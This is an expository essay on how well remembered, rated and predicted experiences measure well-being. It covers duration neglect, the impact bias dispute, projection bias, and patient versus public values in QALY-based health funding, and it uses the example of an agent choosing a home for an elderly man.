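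The results also fit duration neglect better than they fit the exact peak-end formula. Patients' ratings afterwards correlated 0.56 with their average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with their peak pain, 0.33 with their final pain and 0.10 with duration. An average, like the peak-end rule, ignores duration, so the remembered ratings still don't measure total pain. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration or of how an episode begins.

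These memories influence what people choose. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues review, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Of the 21 who reported a clear drop in pain at the end, 17 chose it.

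Two findings count against the objection that these people simply preferred an episode with a better ending and made no mistake. Everyone took their hand out as soon as they were allowed to, and when researchers in related experiments described a long and a short episode side by side, people almost always chose the short one. So people accept that more pain is worse when they can see that they are choosing it, but not when they compare two memories. This supports the integral as a standard for such episodes. However, the episodes were all brief, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain. People may remember duration better in other kinds of episode. A commuter, for example, may well remember the length of the journey better than anything else about it.

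### Comparing ratings between people and over time

Adding up a woman's ratings of her experience over a week requires that a 6 on Monday means the same as a 6 on Friday. If a goal function adds her ratings to her neighbour's, a 6 must also mean the same for both of them.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people use similar enough scales for their ratings to be compared, because the pleasure of a sugar solution and the pain of an electric shock rise with the strength of the stimulus in much the same way from person to person. They also point to the correlation between patients' pain ratings during a colonoscopy and their ratings afterwards. This is weak evidence, because someone who habitually picks high numbers will do so both times, which would produce a correlation even if every patient meant something different by a 6.

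A further group of 53 colonoscopy patients provides a better test, because one observer applied a single standard to all of them. The patients gave no ratings during the procedure. Instead, the observer estimated their discomfort every minute. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated 0.71 with the patients' own evaluations afterwards. However, that leaves about half the variation between patients unexplained, and an observer sees only the pain that a patient shows.

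Differences between cultures are harder to dismiss. Average life satisfaction is about half a standard deviation lower in France than in the United States, as large a gap as the one between unemployed and employed Americans. Kahneman and Riis doubt that French lives feel that much worse. Across 18 rich Western countries, they find that average life satisfaction correlates 0.85 with self-rated health, but self-rated health has almost no correlation with life expectancy (−0.03). The French rate their own health much lower than Americans rate theirs, yet they live three years longer. Life expectancy is only one measure of health, but the pattern suggests that people in some countries describe everything more gloomily than people in others.

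Kahneman and Riis expect this problem to affect ratings of single moments less. They cite a study in which Japanese-American students reported lower well-being than white American students when looking back, but equal well-being when rating their experience as it happened. They do not treat this evidence as conclusive, and they propose using brain recordings to check whether a rating of 4 reflects the same feeling in French and American people.

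Kahneman and colleagues use the neutral point to compare experiences over time. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a pail of slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral has shifted, but the neutral feeling is the same. They suggest that neutral experiences can therefore serve as a fixed zero for comparing different periods or people.

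Two scales with the same zero can still have steps of different sizes. The Celsius and Réaumur temperature scales both put the freezing point of water at 0, but water boils at 100 on one and at 80 on the other. The elderly man might rate his days at 4 before he moves and at 4 a year later. He may feel as he did before, or he may have learned to call a duller day a 4. We cannot tell which from his ratings alone. Kahneman and colleagues accept that a constant scale is unlikely when situations differ radically, as between a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult, but they do not say how radical the difference must be.

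### One number for every feeling

A person can have a headache, feel guilty and enjoy a piece of music at the same time. Measuring instant utility requires combining these feelings into a single number for that moment, and Kahneman and Riis concede that untrained people may not be able to do this. They add that answering questions about life satisfaction requires the same kind of weighing, though less explicitly.

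Their main defence is that people and other animals constantly have to decide whether to continue or stop what they are doing. This requires weighing quite different feelings against each other, which suggests that the brain has some common scale for them. A researcher could therefore ask people whether they are impatient for the present situation to end or would like it to continue. The question applies equally well to pain, boredom and complete absorption in a task.

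Kahneman and Riis acknowledge that the answer also depends on what people expect to happen next. A patient in a dentist's waiting room may be bored and uncomfortable but still hope the wait continues. The answer therefore mixes feeling, forecast and preference, the same mixture that makes choices unreliable evidence of experience. Averaging over many moments reduces the problem if good and bad expectations roughly cancel out.

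A scale can also be too narrow. The colonoscopy patients in the 2003 trial moved a marker between "no pain" and "extreme pain", so they could not record their fear of what the doctor might find. The integral omits whatever the scale doesn't record, even if the axioms are sound. A broader question, such as how the person feels all things considered, would capture the fear, but it would be harder to answer because the patient would have to weigh fear against pain.

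### Where an episode ends

According to Kahneman and colleagues, the axiom that a part's value doesn't depend on the other parts concerns feelings, not the events that cause them. It can seem false when applied to events, because whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. But if a morning of tennis spoils the walk, the instant utility of the walk will be lower, so the record will already include the effect.

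Kahneman and Riis illustrate the reply with someone who wins the lottery in two successive months. Winning $1,000 and then $1,000,000 is better than the reverse, because $1,000 is a disappointment after a million. Suppose that a second prize would have to be $100,000 to give as much joy as $1,000 gave when it came first, and that the million feels equally good either way. Then $1,000 followed by $1,000,000 has the same total utility as $1,000,000 followed by $100,000, because the order of the feelings doesn't affect the total.

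This rescues the axiom only if the record includes every feeling that the event affects. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) models how people feel before, during, and after an event, and integrates instant utility over all three periods. In the model, instant utility depends on the gap between what people are enjoying, in reality or in imagination, and a reference point that gradually catches up with it. Suppose a restaurant dinner is worth 80 on a 100-point scale, and a week of looking forward to it has raised the diner's reference point to 30. The dinner then provides a gap of only 80 − 30 = 50. Waiting adds pleasure beforehand but reduces it at the dinner, so there is a best length of time to wait. A researcher who measures only the evening would miss the pleasure of the wait and would not see why the meal was slightly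 disappointing.

Memories, and the decisions people base on them, also extend an episode past its end. In the colonoscopy trial, 53% of the prolonged group later had another colonoscopy, against 48% of the ordinary group. This difference could easily be chance, although it became statistically significant once Redelmeier and his colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical histories and findings. If the effect is real, an extra minute of discomfort may lead some patients to a screening that catches a cancer early. The extra minute lowers total utility over the procedure itself but may raise it a great deal over the following decades.

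Widening the boundary solves the problem in principle, but an event's effects can run past any boundary short of the whole life, and nobody has a complete record of a whole life. In practice, a comparison needs only the differences between two options, because whatever would feel the same either way cancels out. The amnesiac's choice between two toasters affects almost nothing beyond breakfast, because he carries no memory of the meal into the rest of his day. A new home would affect nearly every day the elderly man has left, so records of other people's first few weeks after moving would leave out most of what the agent needs to compare.

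## How accurately do people predict their own experience?

If the agent has too few records of other people's moves, it can ask the elderly man to predict how he would feel in each home. Psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting.

People's forecasts can have a small average bias and correlate perfectly with experience, yet still rank the options wrongly. Suppose three elderly people would each feel one point better in a care home than in a flat, on a scale from 0 to 10. All three predict the care home correctly but overestimate the flat by two points. Averaged over both homes, their forecasts are only one point too high. For either home taken alone, the forecasts correlate perfectly with experience, because all three people make the same error. Yet all three rank the flat first, so an agent that relied on their forecasts would choose the worse home every time. A designer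 therefore needs separate evidence on average bias, correlation and ranking, but most of the research measures average bias.

### Ice cream, yogurt and music

Kahneman and colleagues review two early experiments by Kahneman and Snell in which people repeatedly ate the same ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to the same music, for a week. The participants could not predict how their liking for it would change. This may be partly because people have poor theories of taste. Most don't know, for example, that familiarity alone tends to make them like things more.

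The result counts against the assumption, made by economists such as Gary Becker, that people correctly predict how consuming something will change their preferences. But people can misjudge how their tastes will change and still know which of two things they will like better. For example, someone may not know whether a week of yogurt will bore him, yet correctly predict that he will still prefer ice cream at the end of it.

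### The impact bias

In 1998, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues published six studies of more serious events. One was about tenure decisions, which grant or refuse academics a permanent post. The researchers compared the forecasts of academics still awaiting a decision with the happiness of those who had already received one. Those still waiting expected the decision to affect their happiness much more than it seemed to have affected the others.

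*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) later put the results of all six studies on a common scale. In five of them, people overestimated the emotional effect by between 0.46 and 1.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings between people). In the other study there was almost no difference. Psychologists now call this tendency the impact bias. The term covers overestimates of both how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings.

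The tenure comparison used different people for the forecasts and the happiness reports, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups. Such differences cannot explain the bias as a whole, because other studies follow the same people from forecast to experience and still find a gap.

One proposed cause is focalism, the tendency to think about an imagined event and little else, even though work, meals and friends will also affect how one feels when it happens. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, college football fans overestimated how much their team's victory or defeat would affect their happiness. They also overestimated how much they would think about the game afterwards, which partly explained the first error. Their overestimate of the effect on happiness shrank, but did not disappear, when they first considered what else would occupy them in the days after the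 game. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, use the related term "focusing illusion" for exaggerating the importance of whatever currently has one's attention.

Another cause is neglect of adaptation. People's responses to a change usually fade as they get used to it, and people tend to underestimate how much. With bad events, they also overlook their own ability to cope, which psychologists call immune neglect. Kahneman and colleagues add that people often judge a lasting state by imagining the transition into it. When asked what it is like to be paraplegic, for example, they think of the tragedy of becoming paraplegic. The elderly man might likewise judge the care home by the day he would hand over his keys, although he would spend far more days living there.

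### The dispute over the question

Levine and colleagues argue that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. Usually, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time after it. Once the event has happened, they rate how happy they are in general, but this time the researchers don't mention the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be asking how they will feel about the event, in which case their predictions and later ratings measure different feelings.

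To test this, they recruited students three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and analysed the answers of 394 who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. The students predicted, from 1 to 9, how happy they would feel just after the election if Obama won and if McCain won. One to three days after Obama's victory, a random half rated how happy they felt in general, and the rest rated how happy they felt about his election.

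The general ratings showed the usual bias. McCain's supporters had overestimated their unhappiness by 1.44 standard deviations, and Obama's had overestimated their happiness by 0.48. The bias disappeared when the question was about the election. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

Obama's supporters had also predicted almost the same happiness whether they were asked about their feelings in general (7.43) or about his victory (7.50), as one would expect if they took both questions to mean the same thing. Levine and colleagues then asked another group of students a similar general question, followed by how they had understood it. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% said they had thought it was about the election.

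Focalism differs from misreading the question. A student shows focalism if she understands that the question is about her whole week and wrongly expects the election to dominate it, whereas a student who thinks the question is only about the election may predict her feelings about it accurately. In a further experiment on exam grades, Levine and colleagues made the general question clearer by first asking students how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Predictions became less extreme. Predicted happiness fell from 8.44 to 7.38 for a grade better than expected and rose from 4.33 to 5.14 for a worse one.

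Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated the intensity of their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations, but the figure depended heavily on what researchers asked about the experience and when. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert argued that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted their claim, used a faulty classification, miscoded some results, and pooled conditions designed to produce opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), which reports the figures Wilson and Gilbert obtained after making corrections.

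| What people rated, and when | Overestimate, Levine and colleagues | Overestimate, Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| Feelings in general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

The disagreement is mostly about the last two rows. Each rests on only seven studies, so a few coding decisions, such as whether a vacation is a good event, a bad one or both, can change the result a lot. It is hard to tell from these rows alone whether people overestimate their feelings about an event slightly or moderately. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general feelings.

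Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a delay. Gilbert and colleagues had asked people to predict how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper article about a child's death. The people who then read it answered two questions about how well written and absorbing it was before rating their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought this amounted to asking immediately, because the readers must still have been thinking about the child. Levine and colleagues tested this with a similar experiment. Their forecasters predicted a rating of 4.92 on a 9-point scale of how bad they would feel. Readers who rated their feelings at once gave 4.33, those who first answered the two questions gave 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video gave 2.93.

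People's forecasts of their immediate reaction were somewhat too high (4.92, against an actual 4.33). Levine and colleagues conclude that the forecasts were accurate because this difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since with just over 90 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias. The experiment does show how quickly such distress can fade, because two minutes of a neutral video reduced it by more than twice the difference between the forecast and the immediate reaction.

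This matters for a goal function that uses total utility, because total utility also counts the time people spend thinking about something else. Even if the elderly man correctly predicts how sad he will be whenever he thinks of his old street, the agent still needs to know how often he will think of it. Levine and colleagues reply that the peaks matter for decisions too. Years after losing a child, parents may be in an ordinary mood most of the time, but nobody would tell them to stop protecting their other children from traffic. Levine and colleagues also suggest that people predict peaks better than durations because they remember peaks better. If so, forecasts of an episode will have some of the same faults as memories of it.

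### Five years after a life event

Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of the same people that did not draw their attention to any event. From 1991 to 2004, participants rated their current life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then answered the question "And how do you think you will feel in five years?" Odermatt and Stutzer studied people who had been widowed, lost their job, become disabled, married, separated or divorced. They compared each group's prediction at the first interview after the event with its life satisfaction five years later. The data for each event contained between about 65,000 and 191,000 yearly observations, mostly from a comparison group of people who had not experienced it.

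On average, recently widowed people predicted that their satisfaction would be 5.80 in five years. Five years later, the average was 6.84. This gap exaggerates the error, because older people in the survey tended to be pessimistic about the future even before they lost a spouse. Some people had also left the survey in the meantime. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore estimated how far losing a spouse had shifted people's predicted and actual satisfaction from their own levels in earlier years, allowing for age and general changes over time. By this measure, widowed people underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.634 points.

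People who had become unemployed or disabled were also too pessimistic, and newly married people were too optimistic. The estimates for separation and divorce changed with the choice of sample and showed no reliable error in either direction.

Widowed people might underestimate their future satisfaction because they don't expect to find a new partner, rather than because they don't expect to get used to being alone. To separate these explanations, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who stayed widowed for at least five years. Their error was similar in size to the error among widowed people overall, and the same pattern held for people who remained disabled. This suggests that people fail to foresee some of their adaptation. Odermatt and Stutzer also checked whether pessimists were more likely to lose their jobs. They looked at workers whose plant had closed, since their employer had not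 singled them out, and found no support for that explanation.

The study addresses part of Levine and colleagues' criticism, because its question about the future did not mention bereavement or anything else that respondents might have mistaken for its subject. But it measures life satisfaction rather than experienced utility. The two questions came one after the other, so respondents may have started from their first answer and adjusted it too little. A recent widow may also feel uncomfortable telling an interviewer that she expects to be happier in five years.

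People also made these forecasts after the event, when they already knew how it felt at first, whereas the elderly man has to predict life in a care home without having lived in one. We can't tell from the German results how much worse his forecast would be. It may not be worse at all, since someone in the middle of a shock may find it particularly hard to imagine feeling otherwise.

### Projection bias

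The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin turned that difficulty into a formula. They proposed that people correctly foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. This is projection bias. If x is what the person will have or do, the prediction is

predicted utility = (1 − a) × U(x, future tastes) + a × U(x, present tastes)

where a lies between 0 and 1. Someone with an a of 0 predicts perfectly, and someone with an a of 1 expects future tastes to be exactly like present ones.

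Suppose a hungry shopper is choosing a pastry to eat tomorrow straight after lunch. If she ate it now, its utility would be 10. Tomorrow, when she is full, it will be only 2. If her a is 0.4, she predicts

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2

She knows that she will want the pastry less after lunch, but she still overestimates its utility by 3.2, which is a times the difference between its present and future values, 0.4 × (10 − 2). If she were going to be just as hungry tomorrow, she would make no error, whatever the value of a. Projection bias therefore does the most harm when people choose for a future self whose tastes differ greatly from their present tastes.

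Failing to predict adaptation is one example of this, since getting used to something is a change of taste. The shopper's mistake is another, although it doesn't involve adaptation.

The formula also works backwards. If we know the prediction, the present value and the true future value, we can calculate a by dividing the error by the change: (5.2 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.4. Odermatt and Stutzer use the same ratio for life events. In the first year after losing a spouse, people's life satisfaction was 1.241 points below its earlier level, and five years later the difference had more or less disappeared. Treating that recovery as complete gives an a of roughly 0.634 / 1.241 = 0.51. On average, then, recently widowed people expected about half of the recovery that actually came. (This a is broader than the one in the original model, because it also includes failure to foresee changes in circumstances,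 such as a new partner.)

An earlier version of the paper, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), distinguishes errors about future feelings from errors about future prospects. A man who has just lost his job may underestimate how far he will get used to unemployment, which makes his forecast too pessimistic, and also overestimate his chances of finding work, which makes it too optimistic. These errors can cancel out, so a group's average forecast can be right even when its members are badly wrong about both their feelings and their prospects.

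People make large errors about their prospects. In Levine and colleagues' exam study, 60% of the students expected a grade in the A range and 18% got one. An agent could correct such errors by looking up how previous classes had done, without knowing anything about the students' feelings.

### Does the better option come out on top?

Projection bias can reverse a ranking even when a is fairly small. Suppose the elderly man now dislikes the idea of living among strangers but would get used to it, while he would gradually become lonely in the flat. The figures below are invented.

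| | Ground-floor flat | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Utility with his present tastes | 8 | 2 |
| Utility with his tastes a year from now | 5 | 7 |
| His prediction if a = 0.4 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.0 |
| His prediction if a = 0.2 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0 |

He ranks the homes correctly when a is 0.2 but not when it is 0.4. The order changes at 0.25. This threshold is low because he prefers the flat by six points today but would prefer the care home by only two points a year from now, so even a small weight on today's feelings is enough to outweigh the future ones.

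Some forecasting errors do not change how people rank their options. If people expected every event to affect them twice as much as it does, they would still put their options in the right order. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people very accurately predict whether an event will feel good or bad, so their forecasts should usually favour the right option when one is pleasant and the other unpleasant.

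idw's *Happiness research* (2019), a press notice about Odermatt and Stutzer's study, says misprediction is especially risky when both options are good, or both bad, and people adapt to one more than to the other. For example, people tend to get used to material goods easily but to social circumstances less easily. Suppose someone expects a larger flat to raise her happiness by 3 points and living near her friends to raise it by 2. If she gets used to almost all the extra space but hardly at all to the company, the lasting gains might be 0.5 points from the flat and 1.5 from living near her friends. She would choose the flat and be less happy than if she had lived near her friends. The German results make such cases plausible, because the size and direction of people's errors varied from one event to another.

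Researchers more often report correlations, which might offer some evidence about ranking. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling in which predicted and experienced emotion correlated at 0.28 on average across 16 studies. Forecasts therefore statistically accounted for about 8% of the variation in experience (0.28 squared). In Levine and colleagues' own election study, the correlation was 0.30 when students rated their general happiness and 0.89 when they rated their feelings about the election.

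The high correlation probably overstates how well students predicted their own happiness, because it pools the supporters of both candidates. If Obama won, his supporters expected a happiness of about 7.5, and McCain's supporters expected about 3. Anyone who knew which candidate a student preferred could therefore have forecast fairly well how the student would feel about the result. The correlation among supporters of the same candidate was probably lower.

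The low figures don't prove that people are bad at predicting how an event will affect them. A student's general happiness in November depends on her health, friends and coursework as well as on who is president, so she could correctly predict the election's effect and still be wrong about her mood because she caught a cold.

Neither figure measures whether people rank options correctly, because both compare different people who went through the same event. Testing a ranking requires knowing how the same person would have felt under each option. This is possible for ice cream and yogurt, since one person can eat both. But the students of 2008 never lived through a McCain victory, and the elderly man will live in only one of the two homes. Comparing similar people who made different moves can show which home tends to be better for people like him, but not whether he ranked the two correctly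 for himself.

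## What happens in health policy when predictions replace experience?

A health agency that decides which treatments to fund faces much the same problem as the agent with two homes to offer, because it has to choose now for people who will live with the result later. Its one advantage is that many people already live with the conditions it deals with, and researchers can ask them how they are. Most agencies nevertheless value those conditions by asking members of the public, most of whom have never had them.

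### How an agency values a year of life

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines how long people live with how good their health is. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, so five years in a condition with a value of 0.6 make 3 QALYs. To judge a new treatment, an agency divides its extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides. NICE, the body that evaluates medicines for the National Health Service in England, began to apply a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in April 2026 (NICE, 2026). If a treatment costs £20,000 more than the existing one and adds half a QALY, its extra cost is £40,000 per QALY, which is above that range.

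A value such as 0.6 usually combines patients' descriptions of their health with the public's judgements of how bad those health states are. Patients give these descriptions on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible descriptions. A statistical model called a value set then converts each description into a number. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that the value set must be based on the preferences of a representative sample of the British public, and that researchers must elicit these preferences with a choice-based method.

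The usual method is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a condition and asks a woman to imagine living with it for ten years and then dying. She then says how many years in full health would be as good. If she says seven, she would give up three years to avoid the condition, and its value is 7/10 = 0.7. In general, if someone regards x years in full health as equal to t years with the condition, its value is x/t.

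*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest British value set, for which 1,200 adults each valued ten health states in this way. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative values. The worst state on the questionnaire has a value of −0.567, so ten years in it count for 5.67 QALYs less than dying immediately.

The woman's answer is a form of decision utility, since she is choosing between two imagined lives. But unless she has had the condition, she has to predict what it would be like, and any error in her prediction affects the value.

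### How patients' answers differ

People who have a condition generally rate it as less bad than people who don't. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, review several examples, many from their own research. Patients with diabetes or emphysema rated the quality of life with their illness higher than healthy people did. People with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people expect theirs would be in that position.

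The gap can be very large for a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. In a study of imaginary cancer operations, about a tenth of participants said they would rather be dead than live with a colostomy or with a wound infection that took a year to heal. Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked people with colostomies to imagine they had 120 months to live and to say how many of those months they would give up to have normal bowel function. The median answer was 18, which gives a value of 102/120 = 0.85. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but few of these patients can have thought they would be better off dead.

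The same discrepancy appears at the bottom of the scale. Among 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over, 1.8% described health states that the older British value set scores as worse than being dead. Their answers to other questions about their lives suggest that most of them would not have agreed that their state was worse than being dead.

Part of the explanation is that healthy people underestimate how much patients adapt. When researchers used experience sampling for a week, the moods of dialysis patients and healthy people differed only slightly. Attention matters too. A time trade-off interview seems very likely to produce the focusing illusion that Kahneman and Sugden describe, because respondents read a list of five problems and aren't prompted to think about anything else.

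Or patients and the public may feel the same about a condition but use the scale differently. A man who has been very ill may call his present state an 80 out of 100 because he is comparing it with his worst week. Loewenstein and Ubel report evidence that this happens. For example, older people understand "perfect health" differently from young people and therefore report less decline than they otherwise would.

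Researchers tested whether a shift in how patients use the rating scale explains the whole gap between their ratings and those of healthy people. They asked both groups to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and an unpleasant boss to quadriplegia, before rating diabetes or emphysema. Such a shift should have led patients to rate the other hardships higher too, but their ratings were no higher. Patients also ranked their own illness as less severe relative to the rest of the list than healthy people did, which a shifted scale cannot explain. The study is good evidence that patients judge their conditions differently, but weaker evidence about their moods, because a patient could rate the other hardships as everybody else does and still have come to give a 6 to an afternoon they would once have rated lower.

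Loewenstein and Ubel also checked whether patients were claiming to be happier than they were. They phoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic. The others thought the call was for a general university survey and did not know that the caller knew about their illness. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction on average.

### Two conditions, two orders of priority

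If patients rated every condition higher than the public does by the same proportion of its distance from full health, all cures would lose the same proportion of their value and their ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when the public is too pessimistic about one condition and too optimistic about another. In the following invented example, condition X is a loss of mobility that people adapt to well, and condition Y is a recurring depression that they hardly adapt to. Each cure costs £110,000 and lasts ten years.

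| | Using the public's values | Using patients' values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year with X | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| QALYs gained by curing X | (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5 | (1 − 0.75) × 10 = 2.5 |
| Cost per QALY for X | £22,000 | £44,000 |
| Value of a year with Y | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| QALYs gained by curing Y | (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4 | (1 − 0.45) × 10 = 5.5 |
| Cost per QALY for Y | £27,500 | £20,000 |

The agency would cure X first if it used the public's values but Y first if it used patients' values, even though the illnesses and treatments are the same in both cases. With patients' values, the cure for X would also cost too much to fund at all under NICE's present threshold.

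Because patients rate life with X higher than the public does, using their values lowers the measured benefit of curing X but raises the measured benefit of extending patients' lives. A drug that keeps someone with X alive for ten more years without curing it gains 5 QALYs on the public's values and 7.5 on patients' values.

### Dolan and Kahneman against choices

Health economists have mostly valued health by preference, as the British Office of Health Economics points out in a report on happiness research (OHE, 2011). The economist Irving Fisher called this sort of utility "wantability" in 1918. In *OHE Annual Lecture 2007*, Kahneman (2007) admitted that he knew "essentially nothing" about QALYs except what the economist Paul Dolan had taught him. He did know about contingent valuation, in which surveys ask people to put a value on public goods, and he thought it raised a very similar problem.

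Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argue in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health* that decision utility is unlikely to produce meaningful data about the utility of different experiences. They want economists to develop measures that focus more directly on experienced utility.

If they are right, asking patients instead of the public to make the time trade-off is not enough to measure experienced utility. Suppose two men with colostomies feel equally well from day to day. One wants to see his granddaughter finish school and won't give up a single month of life to be rid of the colostomy, which gives a value of 1. The other has no such plans and would give up three years out of ten, which gives 0.7. The difference reflects how much each man wants a long life, not how a colostomy feels. Both men must also predict how much better they would feel without one. "Experience-based"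 values derived from patients' trade-offs are therefore still decision utilities, even though the patients know the condition at first hand.

Replacing trade-offs with recorded moods would avoid these difficulties but create a new one. A QALY needs a zero that stands for being dead, because the agency has to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. A record of moods has only a neutral point. Neutral time adds nothing to total utility, so an extra year of feeling neutral would count as no better than being dead, even though many people would want that year. An agency could choose a different zero, but it would have to justify that choice with something other than the recorded moods.

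### Loewenstein and Ubel against relying on either

In a paper published the same year, Loewenstein and Ubel respond to Kahneman's general proposal that experienced utility should guide public policy. They accept half of his case, agreeing that people's choices are too full of mistakes to serve as the standard of welfare.

In one study, participants chose between two operations for cancer. The first cures 80% of patients and the other 20% die. The second also cures 80%, but only 16% die, and the remaining 4% survive with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90% of participants said that each complication was better than death, so they should have preferred the second operation, but most chose the first. These people chose against their own forecast of life with a complication, so a bad forecast did not cause the mistake.

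Loewenstein and Ubel nevertheless reject experienced utility as the sole measure, because it gives almost no weight to losses that people adapt to.

| Condition | Patients' moods | What patients would give up for normal function |
|---|---|---|
| Colostomy | Similar to those of people without one | A median of 15% of their remaining life |
| Kidney failure, on dialysis | Slightly different from those of healthy people | For many, more than half of their remaining life |

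The dialysis figures come from separate studies published almost 30 years apart, so they don't describe the same patients, but the contrast is still striking. An agency that relied on moods alone would see little reason to spend money on preventing kidney failure or spinal injuries, even though people with these conditions would give up a great deal to be rid of them. Loewenstein and Ubel say that such an agency might treat a rise in cases of paraplegia as neutral for welfare. That overstates the point a little, because adaptation takes time and is often incomplete. Total utility would count both the bad early months and any lasting difference.

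Loewenstein and Ubel try to find out whether the patients' choices show that they value something other than mood or are mistakes too, using an experiment on people's predictions. They asked participants to recall good and bad events in their own lives and say whether their feelings about them had grown or faded. Participants then gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In a further study, however, the exercise did not significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. Participants seemed just as anxious to avoid a disability after learning that they would probably be fairly happy with it.

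Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about what they can do as well as how they feel. A dialysis patient may be cheerful most of the time and still mind that she cannot travel. This is plausible, but the experiment's results could have another explanation. The time trade-off draws attention to the condition, and people who know that feelings fade may not use that knowledge when they have to name a number of years. Patients can make the same error, since a man asked about his colostomy may overestimate how much happier he would be without it, just as healthy people overestimate how unhappy they would be with one.

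Their evidence about dying has a similar weakness. Participants compared patients who died at 70 after a month in intensive care, and said how much healthy life they would give up for a better final month, such as one with less pain or more support for the family. The median was between 7 and 8 months for a single improvement. Since the improvement lasted only a month, the participants cannot have been adding up moments as total utility requires. They may think that the end of a life has special importance, or they may have been thinking about little except that month because the researchers had just described it.

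Loewenstein and Ubel recommend combining evidence about patients' experience with people's own judgment. For public spending, they suggest that experts explain to a random sample of the population what patients actually experience, preferably using reports that patients made at the time. The group would then take its time deliberating and propose a policy. Its members could still decide that mobility or independence matters even to someone whose mood has recovered, but they would no longer decide this because they imagined him to be miserable. A patient choosing her own treatment would receive the same information in her decision materials and could give it whatever weight she liked.

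### The argument that the public pays

A common defence of using the public's values does not depend on whether the public predicts well. Taxpayers fund the health service, and any of them may need it one day, so they have a claim to decide what it buys. Some defenders add that adaptation should not affect the values at all, since patients who learn to live with less would otherwise lose priority for treatment. (How much moral weight an adapted outlook deserves is a separate dispute.)

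On the other side, the main argument for asking patients, given in *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, is that they understand their condition better than someone trying to imagine it. This matters most when the treatment is unusual, because a person who has never done daily physiotherapy to clear her lungs will struggle to say how many years of life she would trade to avoid it.

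Taxpayers have a strong claim to decide how much to spend and who should come first, but this gives them no special knowledge of what dialysis is like. When the public answers time trade-off questions, a value of 0.7 combines a guess about life with the condition and a judgement about how many years of life it would be worth giving up to avoid it. An informed panel of the kind Loewenstein and Ubel propose would take the facts from patients and leave the judgement to the public.

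### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Most agencies prefer values from the general population. The cystic fibrosis study lists agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada that require them wherever possible.

Sweden is the main exception. Its guidance has long favoured experience-based values, and Swedish researchers have built value sets from them. Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*, used time trade-offs and ratings by people who were in the health states they valued. In an earlier Swedish set for the three-level questionnaire, most problems reduced the value of a year by less than in the British set, and anxiety or depression reduced it most. Aronsson, Husberg and colleagues (2015), in *Differences between hypothetical and experience-based value sets for EQ-5D used in Sweden*, compared the British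 and Swedish sets because the choice of set affects which medicines look like good value.

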